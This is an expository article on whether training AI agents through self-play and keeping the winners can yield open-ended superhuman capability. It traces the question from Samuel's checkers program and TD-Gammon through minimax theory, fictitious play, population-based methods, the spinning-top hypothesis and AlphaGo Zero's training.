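# Whether Training AI Systems Against Each Other and Keeping the Winners Can Produce Open-Ended Superhuman Capability

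## What the proposal is and the terms it needs

Self-play is a method of training an artificial intelligence (AI) system against current or earlier copies of itself. Programs that learned largely in this way play Go, chess and poker better than any human. These results motivate a more ambitious proposal, which is to let many AI systems compete, remove the losers, copy the winners with small alterations, and repeat. If the process kept working, it might produce capability that continues to grow, passes the human level, and extends well beyond the game the systems competed in.

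The selection step, sometimes called "pruning the best performers", keeps the best agents and removes the rest. Population size varies. In the smallest version, one agent plays its own latest copy, and removing the loser means overwriting the old network with the new one. At the large end, population-based training runs many agents in parallel and replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest.

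The idea is almost as old as AI research. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described an IBM 704 program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features. For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's scoring formula. When Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and three black marks usually triggered a drastic, arbitrary change to its formula, intended to get it out of a dead end.

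Samuel's checkers program needed only eight or ten hours of machine time to learn to play better than he did. A follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that an improved version still could not outplay masters. Samuel had also specified by hand that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He pointed out that if he had specified the opposite, the program would have learned to play better "give-away" checkers. Somebody has to set the goal towards which competition improves play.

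### One round of self-play

This kind of training usually uses reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that measures how well things went. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, now usually a neural network. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to get more reward. Unlike in supervised learning, it isn't given the right answer for each situation. In a board game, the reward typically comes only at the end, so the agent must work out which of its many moves helped or hurt.

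*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) is the classic demonstration that self-play can cope with this. TD-Gammon was a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, that took a backgammon position and estimated how the game would end. Each round of training went as follows.

The network's weights start out random. On each turn, the program rolls the dice, the network scores every position that a legal move could reach, and the program plays the move with the highest score for the side whose turn it is. The same network plays both sides. At first it plays backgammon very badly, and because both sides move randomly, a game can last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 between humans.

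After each move the program compares the network's new estimate with its previous one and changes the weights:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t

Here w stands for the weights, Y(t) for the estimate at move t, and ∇Y(k) for the direction in weight space that would raise the estimate at move k. The constant α sets the size of the step, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning and, one move later, 60%. The update raises the earlier estimate slightly, and the ones before it by less and less. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so the update moves the last few estimates towards that result. Over many games, the corrections reach positions closer and closer to the opening. The next game uses the updated network for both sides, so the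 opponent improves by exactly as much as the learner.

In this loop, the learning rule changes one network over many games, and no losers are removed. Whether selection adds anything to that is a separate question.

After a few thousand games the networks had learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed enemy pieces, and after tens of thousands they had learned subtler ideas. With only the raw board as input, the best network taught itself to play at a decent intermediate level. It needed 200,000 games to match Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. The versions of TD-Gammon that went on to face champions were only partly self-taught, because they also used features of the position that Tesauro had designed by hand and, later, a short look-ahead search.

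Backgammon also happened to suit self-play because the dice push play into positions that neither side would have sought out, so the network sees a wide range of them. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, a program can settle into a narrow set of positions where a horrible strategy looks perfectly consistent when played against itself. Researchers had already encountered this problem in checkers and Go.

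### Measuring strength, and the word "superhuman"

AI researchers often borrow the Elo rating from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference d between two players' numbers predicts the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, and 1/1.32 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should win about 76 games in 100 if draws are impossible. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction, so they change much more after an upset than after an expected win.

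Suppose a program is trained for ten rounds, and each new version beats the one before it 76% of the time. The ten steps add up to 2,000 Elo points, and the Elo formula then makes the last version a 100,000-to-1 favourite against the original. This calculation assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that a better player beats all worse ones. But strength can also be cyclic, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, players who always choose rock, always choose paper or always choose scissors would settle at the same Elo rating in a balanced pool, although the winner of any match between two different types is certain. In a game with enough cycles like this, each version can beat its predecessor while the newest loses to the oldest. A rising Elo curve from a self-play run therefore needs to be checked against opponents from outside the run.

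"Superhuman" here means better than the best humans at a stated task and under stated test conditions. The backgammon program TD-Gammon shows why the conditions matter. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38, and version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Robertie thought it would be the favourite against any human in a long session because it never tires. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's best players, judged its feel for positions "far better than mine", and players changed their standard opening moves after its analysis. But the program narrowly lost all three samples, and a few dozen games with dice are too few to separate players that close, so the fair reading is near parity.

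In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) reserve "artificial superhuman intelligence" for a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as superhuman only in a narrow sense.

### Three claims in one

For the proposal to work, opponents must provide an endless supply of suitably hard tasks, selection must preserve the winners' gains, and the resulting skill must be useful outside the game. Any of these conditions could hold while the others fail, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

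Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) make the fullest early argument that opponents can supply new tasks, in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They imagine a solitary player placing black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the exercise into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Without opponents, researchers have to keep inventing environments by hand, a bottleneck known as "the problem problem". Training against opponents avoids this bottleneck because each improvement on one side changes what the other side has to learn. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of self-generated challenges an autocurriculum.

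Pollack and Blair (1998) tested a version of this in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*. They dropped Tesauro's learning rule and used a very simple form of the proposal. A champion network, starting with all its weights at zero, played a copy of itself with random noise added to the weights, and the champion was changed if the copy won. To compare the effects of different opponents, they had the champion and the copy each play a third network instead, and changed the champion only if it lost every game while the copy won every game. Against a weak fixed opponent, learning started fast and then tapered off. Against a strong one, it began very slowly and sped up later. Learning went best when the current champion served as the opponent, which kept the chance of winning near one half throughout. Each curve averages only four runs, but the mechanism is clear enough,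 since a win or a loss carries little information when the winner is easy to predict.

A well-matched opponent can still pose the same problems repeatedly. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the autocurriculum "endlessly chases its own tail", as Leibo and colleagues put it. They ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not". They guess that humans escape the cycles through long cultural memory. Researchers can use game theory to identify which games contain cycles, and long training runs to see whether new strategies keep appearing or progress levels off.

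Selection can also fail to keep the gains, and Pollack and Blair got it to work only after carefully tuning how convincingly a challenger had to win. Their first networks improved quickly and then declined to mediocre play, because a challenger could beat a better champion by luck and take its place. They named this the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who held the heavyweight title for nine months. To reduce the role of luck, they had the networks play each pair of games with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed. They also stopped replacing the champion when a challenger won, and instead moved the champion's weights 5% of the way toward the challenger's. During training, they raised the number of games a challenger had to win from 3 out of 4 to 7 out of 8. By generation 100,000, the champion won 40% of its games against a moderately good public program. When they repeated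 the run ten times with the same schedule, only one of the ten players was even competitive. When they instead tied each increase in the winning requirement to the challengers' actual success rate, all ten were competitive.

Samuel had met the same difficulty four decades earlier. In his first 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and he called the learning erratic. In a second series, he let Beta adopt Alpha's formula only after Alpha had won a majority of games. Alpha's record went from 16 wins and 12 losses to 18 wins, 4 losses and 6 draws, and the learning became far steadier. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the stricter rule, because Samuel made three other changes at the same time and a programming error switched off the adoption step for part of the series. Evidence for or against this claim comes from matches against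 old versions and from deliberate searches for an opponent that beats the finished policy. A policy's exploitability is how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it.

Transfer means improvement on tasks that were not part of training, so it can be established only by testing on such tasks, not by winning more games. Early authors made modest claims about it. Samuel wrote that his approach required reprogramming for each new application. He also listed what made checkers suitable, including a definite goal and known rules, and remarked that many problems of economic importance lack known rules. Tesauro added that a game is easy to simulate in full, whereas a program learning to trade might have only a fixed stock of historical data. Hughes and colleagues state that self-play of AlphaGo's kind cannot by itself discover science or technology that requires combining insight from distant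 fields.

### What "open-ended" means

Hughes and colleagues define the term relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, scientific papers or successive versions of a Go policy. The observer studies the first t of them and tries to predict a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t,T) for the error of that prediction and E for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence meets two conditions:

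- Novelty: for every t and every T after it, there is some later T′ with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]. However surprising an artifact is to somebody who stopped watching at t, a more surprising one is on its way.
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]. Having watched for longer makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because it stops being surprising once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that keeps switching between unrelated random channels fails on learnability, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. AlphaGo passes both tests when the observers are human experts. Its moves looked improbable to professionals but won. People improved their results by studying those moves, and later versions still beat the people who had studied them.

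Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never find a new version novel. An average club player would be surprised early on but would eventually find the moves too strange to learn anything more from them.

Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned from a vast range of tasks in simulated 3D worlds and whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Read strictly, the novelty condition seems to rule out any fixed board game being endlessly open-ended. Such a game allows only a finite number of distinct deterministic strategies, so one of them must be the most surprising, and nothing after it can be more so. The number is extremely large, though, and a training run may well stall for other reasons long before it reaches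 that limit.

A system can also pass the test and still play unsoundly, because novelty and learnability do not require it to explore the whole game. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play. Hughes and colleagues mention that other researchers beat re-implementations of it with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn, so these systems plainly had not explored the whole game.

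## What game theory guarantees, and for which games

A policy that beat every opponent in training may still lose to a new one. In two-player zero-sum games, however, there is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and certain training methods provably approach it. Self-play against the latest copy of the policy does not always do so. Most of the guarantee disappears in games with more than two players or with shared interests.

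### The strategy that cannot lose on average

Suppose two players choose strategies, p for the first and q for the second, and write u(p,q) for the first player's average payoff. The second player receives −u(p,q). A strategy may be mixed, meaning that it picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such game with finitely many actions

max over p of min over q of u(p,q) = min over q of max over p of u(p,q) = v

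On the left, the first player reveals p and the second then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player reveals q first. Without mixing, revealing first can be a disadvantage, since an opponent who sees "rock" will play "paper". The minimax theorem shows that there is no disadvantage once players may mix. The number v is the value of the game. The first player has a strategy p* that earns at least v against every q, and the second has a strategy q* that limits the first to at most v for every p. Together, p* and q* form a Nash equilibrium.

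In a symmetric game, where both players have the same options and payoffs, v must be 0. If one player could guarantee a positive average payoff, the other could guarantee one too by using the same strategy, but two payoffs that sum to zero can't both be positive. So p* at least breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows p*. A single game of chess or Go isn't symmetric because one side moves first, but a pair of games in which each player moves first once is symmetric.

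The guarantee also holds for whichever equilibrium a training run finds. If two teams train separately and arrive at different equilibrium strategies, each strategy keeps its guarantee when played against the other.

The guarantee is only that a player won't lose on average. Someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, although playing paper would win every game. *Towards Principled Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Symmetric Games* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the success of equilibrium-seeking programs against people to how far people stray from equilibrium in complex games. This explanation rests on an observation about how people play, which is not part of the theorem.

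Exploitability, the average loss to the best-suited opponent, now has a formula, with the loss counted from v:

exploitability(p) = v − min over q of u(p,q)

Exploitability is zero for equilibrium strategies and positive for all others. In a large game nobody can search through every opposing strategy, so researchers usually train an adversary instead, and the adversary's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability.

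### Training against the latest copy, and against all of them

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against its latest copy can cycle without improving. If version 1 plays rock and each round of training finds the best reply, version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Every version beats its predecessor in every game, but version 3,001 is identical to version 1. With a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value, throughout.

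In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player instead chooses the best reply to the opponent's entire history, with every past action counting equally. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence of play when both players break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, then rock seven times, with each run two rounds longer than the last. After 9k² rounds, each has played rock 3k² − 2k times, paper 3k² times and scissors 3k² + 2k times. The best reply to that record would have won 2k more rounds than it lost, so the exploitability of the average strategy is 2k/(9k²), or 2/(9k).

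| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.222 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.111 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.002 |

The shares of rock, paper and scissors approach one third each, though cutting exploitability tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. The average over past versions improves, but the newest strategy doesn't improve at all. At round 90,000 the agent is finishing a run of 599 consecutive scissors, and anyone who noticed could beat it every time. This is a problem for the proposal to remove the losers, because deleting each beaten version discards the strategies that make up the unbeatable mixture.

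Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but convergence can be slow. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, the rate in rock-paper-scissors. Wang disproved this with a ten-action game in which the error shrinks only like t^(−1/3), even with no ties after the first step. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then built, for every whole number n from 2 upwards, a game with (n+1)² − 5 actions per player and a rate of t^(−1/n). In their 76-action game, where n is 8, reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 million times as many rounds. They designed these games to be slow, so fictitious play may converge much faster in games that people actually play.

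### Separating skill from cycles

Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic, but most games combine cycles with real differences in skill. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows how to separate the two. In the paper's notation, φ(v,w) is how well agent v does against agent w, and φ(v,w) = −φ(w,v). A game is transitive if each agent v has a rating f(v) such that φ(v,w) = f(v) − f(w). It is cyclic if each agent's results average to zero over all opponents, so that every win comes with a loss elsewhere. The paper proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

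If program A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and A beats C in only 70%, then subtracting one half from each win probability gives φ(A,B) = 0.4, φ(B,C) = 0.4 and φ(A,C) = 0.2. A program's rating is its average φ over the pool, counting 0 for a match against itself, so A is rated 0.2, B 0 and C −0.2. The differences between these ratings predict φ values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Subtracting the predictions from the actual values leaves 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. These remainders form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, even though A beats both of the other programs.

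Every game splits this way, so the theorem does not determine how large the cyclic part is in any particular game. The split also depends on the pool, because each rating is an average over the pool.

Self-play relies on the transitive part of a game. When that part dominates, a current copy of the agent is a better training opponent than a fixed one because it keeps the games close, as it did in Pollack and Blair's work on backgammon.

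In games dominated by cycles, self-play makes no overall progress. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc and φ(v,w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The best reply to a point on the rim is the point a quarter turn away, so an agent that finds the best reply in every round of self-play is back where it started after four rounds.

### Keeping a population

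Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are a family of training methods that deal with cycles by keeping old policies. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure:

1. Start with one policy, which may act at random.
2. Play all the policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game, and choose a mixture of the policies in it.
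4. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents sampled from that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2.

Different choices at step 3 reproduce older methods. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives self-play against the latest copy, and equal weights give fictitious play. Choosing an equilibrium of the small game gives double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, if double oracle starts with rock, it adds paper next. The equilibrium between those two is to always play paper, so the next policy is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No reply gains anything against that mix, so the process stops at the exact equilibrium, which fictitious play only approaches.

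Double oracle always finishes. Each round adds at least one new policy until none helps, so there can't be more rounds than policies, as *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) explains. That limit is of little practical use, because even small games have astronomically many policies. The guarantee also assumes that step 4 finds a best reply, but *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find one in complex tasks. Playing the games needed to fill in the table is PSRO's main computational burden, according to *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026).

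That expense is a reason to prune the population, but pruning can weaken it. Balduzzi and colleagues score one population against another by letting each side choose its best mixture of members. They proved that adding a policy never lowers a population's score against any rival, so deleting one never raises it. Deleting a policy is certain to be harmless if the remaining policies can jointly reproduce what it did. Poor results so far don't show that a policy is safe to delete. In a population of rock and paper, for example, rock beats nothing and loses to paper, but without rock the population has no policy that beats scissors.

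PSRO with equilibrium mixtures can stop too early. In the disc game, three agents close to the centre can already form an unbeatable mixture. Three agents at the rim would beat an exploitable opponent by much more, but the method provides no incentive to find them. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed training each policy in the equilibrium mixture only against those it already beats or ties, so that it builds on its strengths.

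They tested the idea on Colonel Blotto, where each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas and tries to win the most areas, and on a continuous game of the same type. With equal training budgets, their variant beat the other methods, and the final agent from self-play did worst. But when they kept every agent that self-play produced, that collection slightly outperformed both equilibrium-based PSRO and the equal-weights version at Blotto, though it came last in the other game. Much of the benefit in Blotto therefore seems to have come from keeping earlier agents.

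### Spinning tops

How many policies a population needs depends on where the cycles are. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) hypothesized that the strategies in games people play for enjoyment form the shape of a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the number of strategies of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. Under this hypothesis, few strategies are so bad that they lose to everything, a huge number of mediocre ones beat one another in cycles, and near the top the cycles thin out until skill decides almost every game.

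"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves a result about strategies of intermediate skill. Suppose each player can send the other n bits of information through its choice of moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Then there are 2ⁿ numbered strategies that each encode their own number in their opening moves, decode the opponent's, look up in a shared table who is supposed to win, and play to produce that result. The table can assign any results, including a cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, each player can fill its own half of the board, 180 points, in any order, which conveys about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. For tic-tac-toe, the same method guarantees a cycle of 47.

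No sensible player would use these strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect them to be weak. The proof therefore shows that enormous cycles exist, but not that they disappear among strong players. That part of the hypothesis matters more for training, and the evidence for it is experimental.

Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine games: 3×3 Hex, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and StarCraft II. Except for StarCraft II, they created roughly 1,000 agents per game from standard search programs by varying the search depth and random seed, and included some agents that tried to lose. They then sorted the agents into layers. The agents in the equilibrium mixture formed the strongest layer. They removed those agents and solved the game again to find the next layer, and so on. In all nine games, the layers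 were widest at medium strength.

These boards are very small. On a 3×3 board, a deep search plays almost perfectly whatever its random seed, so a narrow top is roughly what one would expect and is weak evidence about full-size Go. For StarCraft II, Czarnecki and colleagues used 900 agents from the league that trained DeepMind's AlphaStar, and they caution that the shape may reflect that training process more than the game.

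Games invented for theorists often don't fit the hypothesis. In Blotto, the layers keep widening as play improves. A player who always divides the coins the same way is easy to beat, so better players have to mix over more and more arrangements. Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, seems to behave like Blotto, which is a reason not to extend the hypothesis to every game with hidden information.

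Population size matters because beating the whole training population guarantees real progress if that population contains a complete layer. The equilibrium mixture of a layer never loses on average to an opponent from that layer or a weaker one, so at least one strategy in the mixture doesn't lose to that opponent. A newcomer that beats every strategy in the mixture must therefore come from a stronger layer.

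Czarnecki and colleagues simulated training that starts from the weakest agents and repeatedly replaces the oldest with one that beats the population on average. To make the test hard, they always chose the weakest agent that qualified. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies. Larger ones reached stronger strategies before getting stuck, and above a critical size almost all runs reached the best strategy. No population size was enough in the disc game, while a single agent was enough in a purely transitive game. Nobody can work out the critical size for a large game without searching the whole game. A practical shortcut is to start with stronger agents, for instance by first imitating human experts, because there should be fewer styles to cover at that level.

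Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They collected over a billion game records from two online chess servers, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and analysed samples of 120,000 Lichess games per month. They measured the width at each rating by the size of the layers and by the number of rock-paper-scissors triples. Both measures peaked at ratings of 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and shrank towards the strongest and weakest players.

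Sanjaya and colleagues infer that cycles hold players back at those ratings. The coincidence supports this less than it seems to, because online rating systems typically start all newcomers at the same rating, which alone would crowd players into one band. The shape itself is better evidence than the results from small boards, since it comes from a full-size game and from players no researcher designed. But it covers only the range of human skill, and the proposal is about what happens above that range.

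### Three players, or shared interests

Ge and colleagues use a three-player vote to show how the guarantee fails. Each player chooses 0 or 1. Anyone in a majority of two gains 1 point, and the player left alone loses 2. If all three agree, nobody gains, since payoffs must sum to zero. Everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 1 are both equilibria. An agent that has learned to choose 1 loses 2 points every round when it joins two players who choose 0.

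Random play doesn't solve the problem. Against two players who always agree, a player who chooses 0 or 1 with equal chance loses 1 point per round on average, and no fixed strategy guarantees a better result. In a two-player symmetric game, the best average a player can guarantee is 0. More self-play can't help either, because it doesn't reveal which convention the other two players use.

Self-play can also produce agents that fail with new partners when both players want exactly the same outcome. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give an example in which both players earn 1 if they choose the same letter, a or b, and nothing otherwise. One self-play run may settle on a and another on b. Each resulting agent earns 1 with a copy of itself, but the two earn nothing when paired with each other. MacQueen and Wright define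 an agent's vulnerability as its payoff with its training partners minus its payoff with the worst possible new ones. In this example, each agent's vulnerability is 1, the full payoff of the game.

Many self-play methods ensure that, in hindsight, no player could have done noticeably better on average by sticking to one fixed action. In a two-player zero-sum game, this makes the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. In general, it ensures only a weaker outcome called a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play that may depend on the players' shared history. New opponents don't share that history, so an agent that plays its part of the pattern with them may not be in equilibrium.

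Researchers have recovered parts of the guarantee under extra conditions:

- **Shared interests.** Fictitious play converges in potential games, a class that includes games where all players have identical payoffs. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that the worst-case time is exponential. Convergence also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, so the clash between a and b remains.
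- **Populations.** According to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019), the usual PSRO guarantees do not hold beyond two-player zero-sum games. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) replaces the Nash equilibrium in step 3 with a correlated one and studies convergence for any number of players. The policies it finds are still policies for a group that coordinates.
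- **Similar opponents.** Ge and colleagues showed that an agent can secure its equal share if all its opponents use the same strategy and change it slowly. They argue that this roughly holds on gaming platforms with many players. The agent has to adapt to its actual opponents, which self-play from scratch doesn't allow.

MacQueen and Wright's result comes closest to explaining why self-play often works in practice. They consider games that break up into separate two-player contests, each with a constant total payoff, where a player's result is the sum over its contests. This structure alone doesn't make an equilibrium strategy safe when other players change theirs. For example, if players 1 and 2 are busy attacking each other, player 0 can relax in equilibrium, but it loses to each of them if both attack it instead. MacQueen and Wright therefore add a second condition, that any equilibrium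 of the whole game must also be nearly an equilibrium in each contest, meaning that no player could gain more than γ in that contest by switching strategies. A strategy from self-play then has a vulnerability of at most γ times the number of contests its player is in.

Most games don't split exactly, and MacQueen and Wright extended the analysis to games that nearly do. In experiments on Leduc poker, a simplified poker game, they found that self-play reaches strategies in a part of the game that approximately meets both conditions. This may help explain why programs based on self-play have beaten professionals at multiplayer Texas hold 'em without any general guarantee. The finding doesn't carry over to games that depend on alliances or conventions. In Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances, one self-play agent did well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like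 players.

### The ceiling

The minimax theorem also sets a limit on improvement. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy with zero exploitability, the lowest possible. A learner that reaches such a strategy can't lose on average to any opponent, so no opponent gives it a reason to change, and further competition in the same game can't reduce its exploitability.

In a rich game, the limit may be too far off to matter, but the number of strategies is a poor measure of how far off it is. Czarnecki and colleagues put the number of distinct deterministic strategies in tic-tac-toe above 10^567, yet children learn to draw every game. A large game can also supply new opponents practically forever without the program making any progress. A self-play run that followed the huge cycle in Go at a billion versions per second would take more than 10^280 years to return to its start. Each version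 would beat the one before, but the program would be no stronger at the end.

If strong play in chess and Go has the shape of the upper half of a spinning top, the features that make these games suitable for self-play also keep them from being open-ended. Cycles become rarer as skill rises, so a modest population can keep improving, but towards a shrinking set of styles. In games like Blotto, players keep needing new strategies even at the highest level, and simple self-play is least reliable in these games.

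A player can still learn after becoming unbeatable. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding a tie-forcing move to any game would make an equilibrium strategy trivial to find, while leaving all the original strategies and counter-strategies to discover. An agent could keep learning to beat particular weak opponents by larger margins, though in a finite game this learning must also end.

Removing the ceiling doesn't by itself solve the problem. If two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins, there are infinitely many strategies and no equilibrium, and self-play can improve forever by adding one without learning anything useful. An observer could soon predict every future version, so the process fails the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues.

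The ceiling argument is weakest when the set of games itself grows. Each finite game has its own best strategy, but the theorem places no limit on a sequence of different games. The difficulty is finding a source of new games. If a second agent invents tasks and earns a reward whenever the first one fails, the two are playing a single larger zero-sum game. The guarantees may apply to that game, but the inventor's best strategy could well be to set impossible tasks. Designers can instead reward the inventor for tasks that the other agent can only just manage. The two agents then have a partly shared interest, so the game is no longer one for which self-play is guaranteed to work.

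## Self-play in chess, Go, poker and Stratego

Game theory doesn't settle whether a program that trains against its latest copy in a game like Go will cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Alphabet, tested this on a large scale with AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by imitating human experts, and one of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned from no human games.

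### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program with a single neural network, f. Given a position s and the moves leading up to it, the network computes

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p contains a probability for each possible move, and v forecasts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. In training, each search consisted of 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds. One simulation goes as follows:

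1. Start at the current position and move down the tree, always taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the forecasts collected beyond that move, and U is a bonus for moves with few visits so far.
2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet, add it and run the network on it once to get p and v.
3. Use v to update the averages of all the moves on the path, and add one visit to each.

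The bonus is

U = c · P · √(total visits in this position) / (1 + N)

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to it, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position's moves 100 times in total. A move with P = 0.6, Q = 0.50 and 80 visits scores 0.50 + 0.07 = 0.57. A move with P = 0.1, Q = 0.55 and only 4 visits scores 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75, so the next simulation explores that one, even though the network gave it a sixth of the probability.

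When the search ends, each move's share of the visits gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p does. The program picks its move from π, plays the game out against itself, and records the result z as 1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third discourages large weights. If the network gave a move a 10% probability and the search spent 60% of its visits on it, training raises that probability towards 60%. The next search starts from a better network and finds better moves again.

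DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as learning from "the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself". That description leaves out the search, which is the main source of the network's improvement. The opponent is only as good as the learner, but the search finds better moves than the network would choose by itself. At the end of the longest training run, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Even without search, it was rated just below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion using 176 graphics processors.

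AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. It played on one machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human expert moves. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first day of self-play training.

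A second training run used a network twice as deep and took 40 days and 29 million games. This version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. So the evidence that AlphaGo Zero is superhuman comes from matches against other programs, most of them related to it. Later tests on KataGo, an open program of the same type, found weaknesses that such matches don't reveal.

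Learning was smooth, without the oscillations that earlier research had led people to expect. Go has no hidden information, so perfect play doesn't require randomizing between moves, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Two design choices probably also helped. The program chose the first 30 moves of each game partly at random, which spread training over many kinds of position, and it trained on the most recent 500,000 games (20 batches of 25,000), so older games stayed in the training data for a while.

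### The promotion gate

AlphaGo Zero included a selection step. After every 1,000 training updates, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and if it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network in generating self-play games. The aim was to avoid promoting a network that had merely been lucky, the problem Pollack and Blair had encountered in backgammon. If the games are independent, a network of equal strength wins more than 220 out of 400 only about 2% of the time. But the test also rejects some stronger networks. A network with a true win rate of 55%, a lead of about 35 Elo points, fails about half the time.

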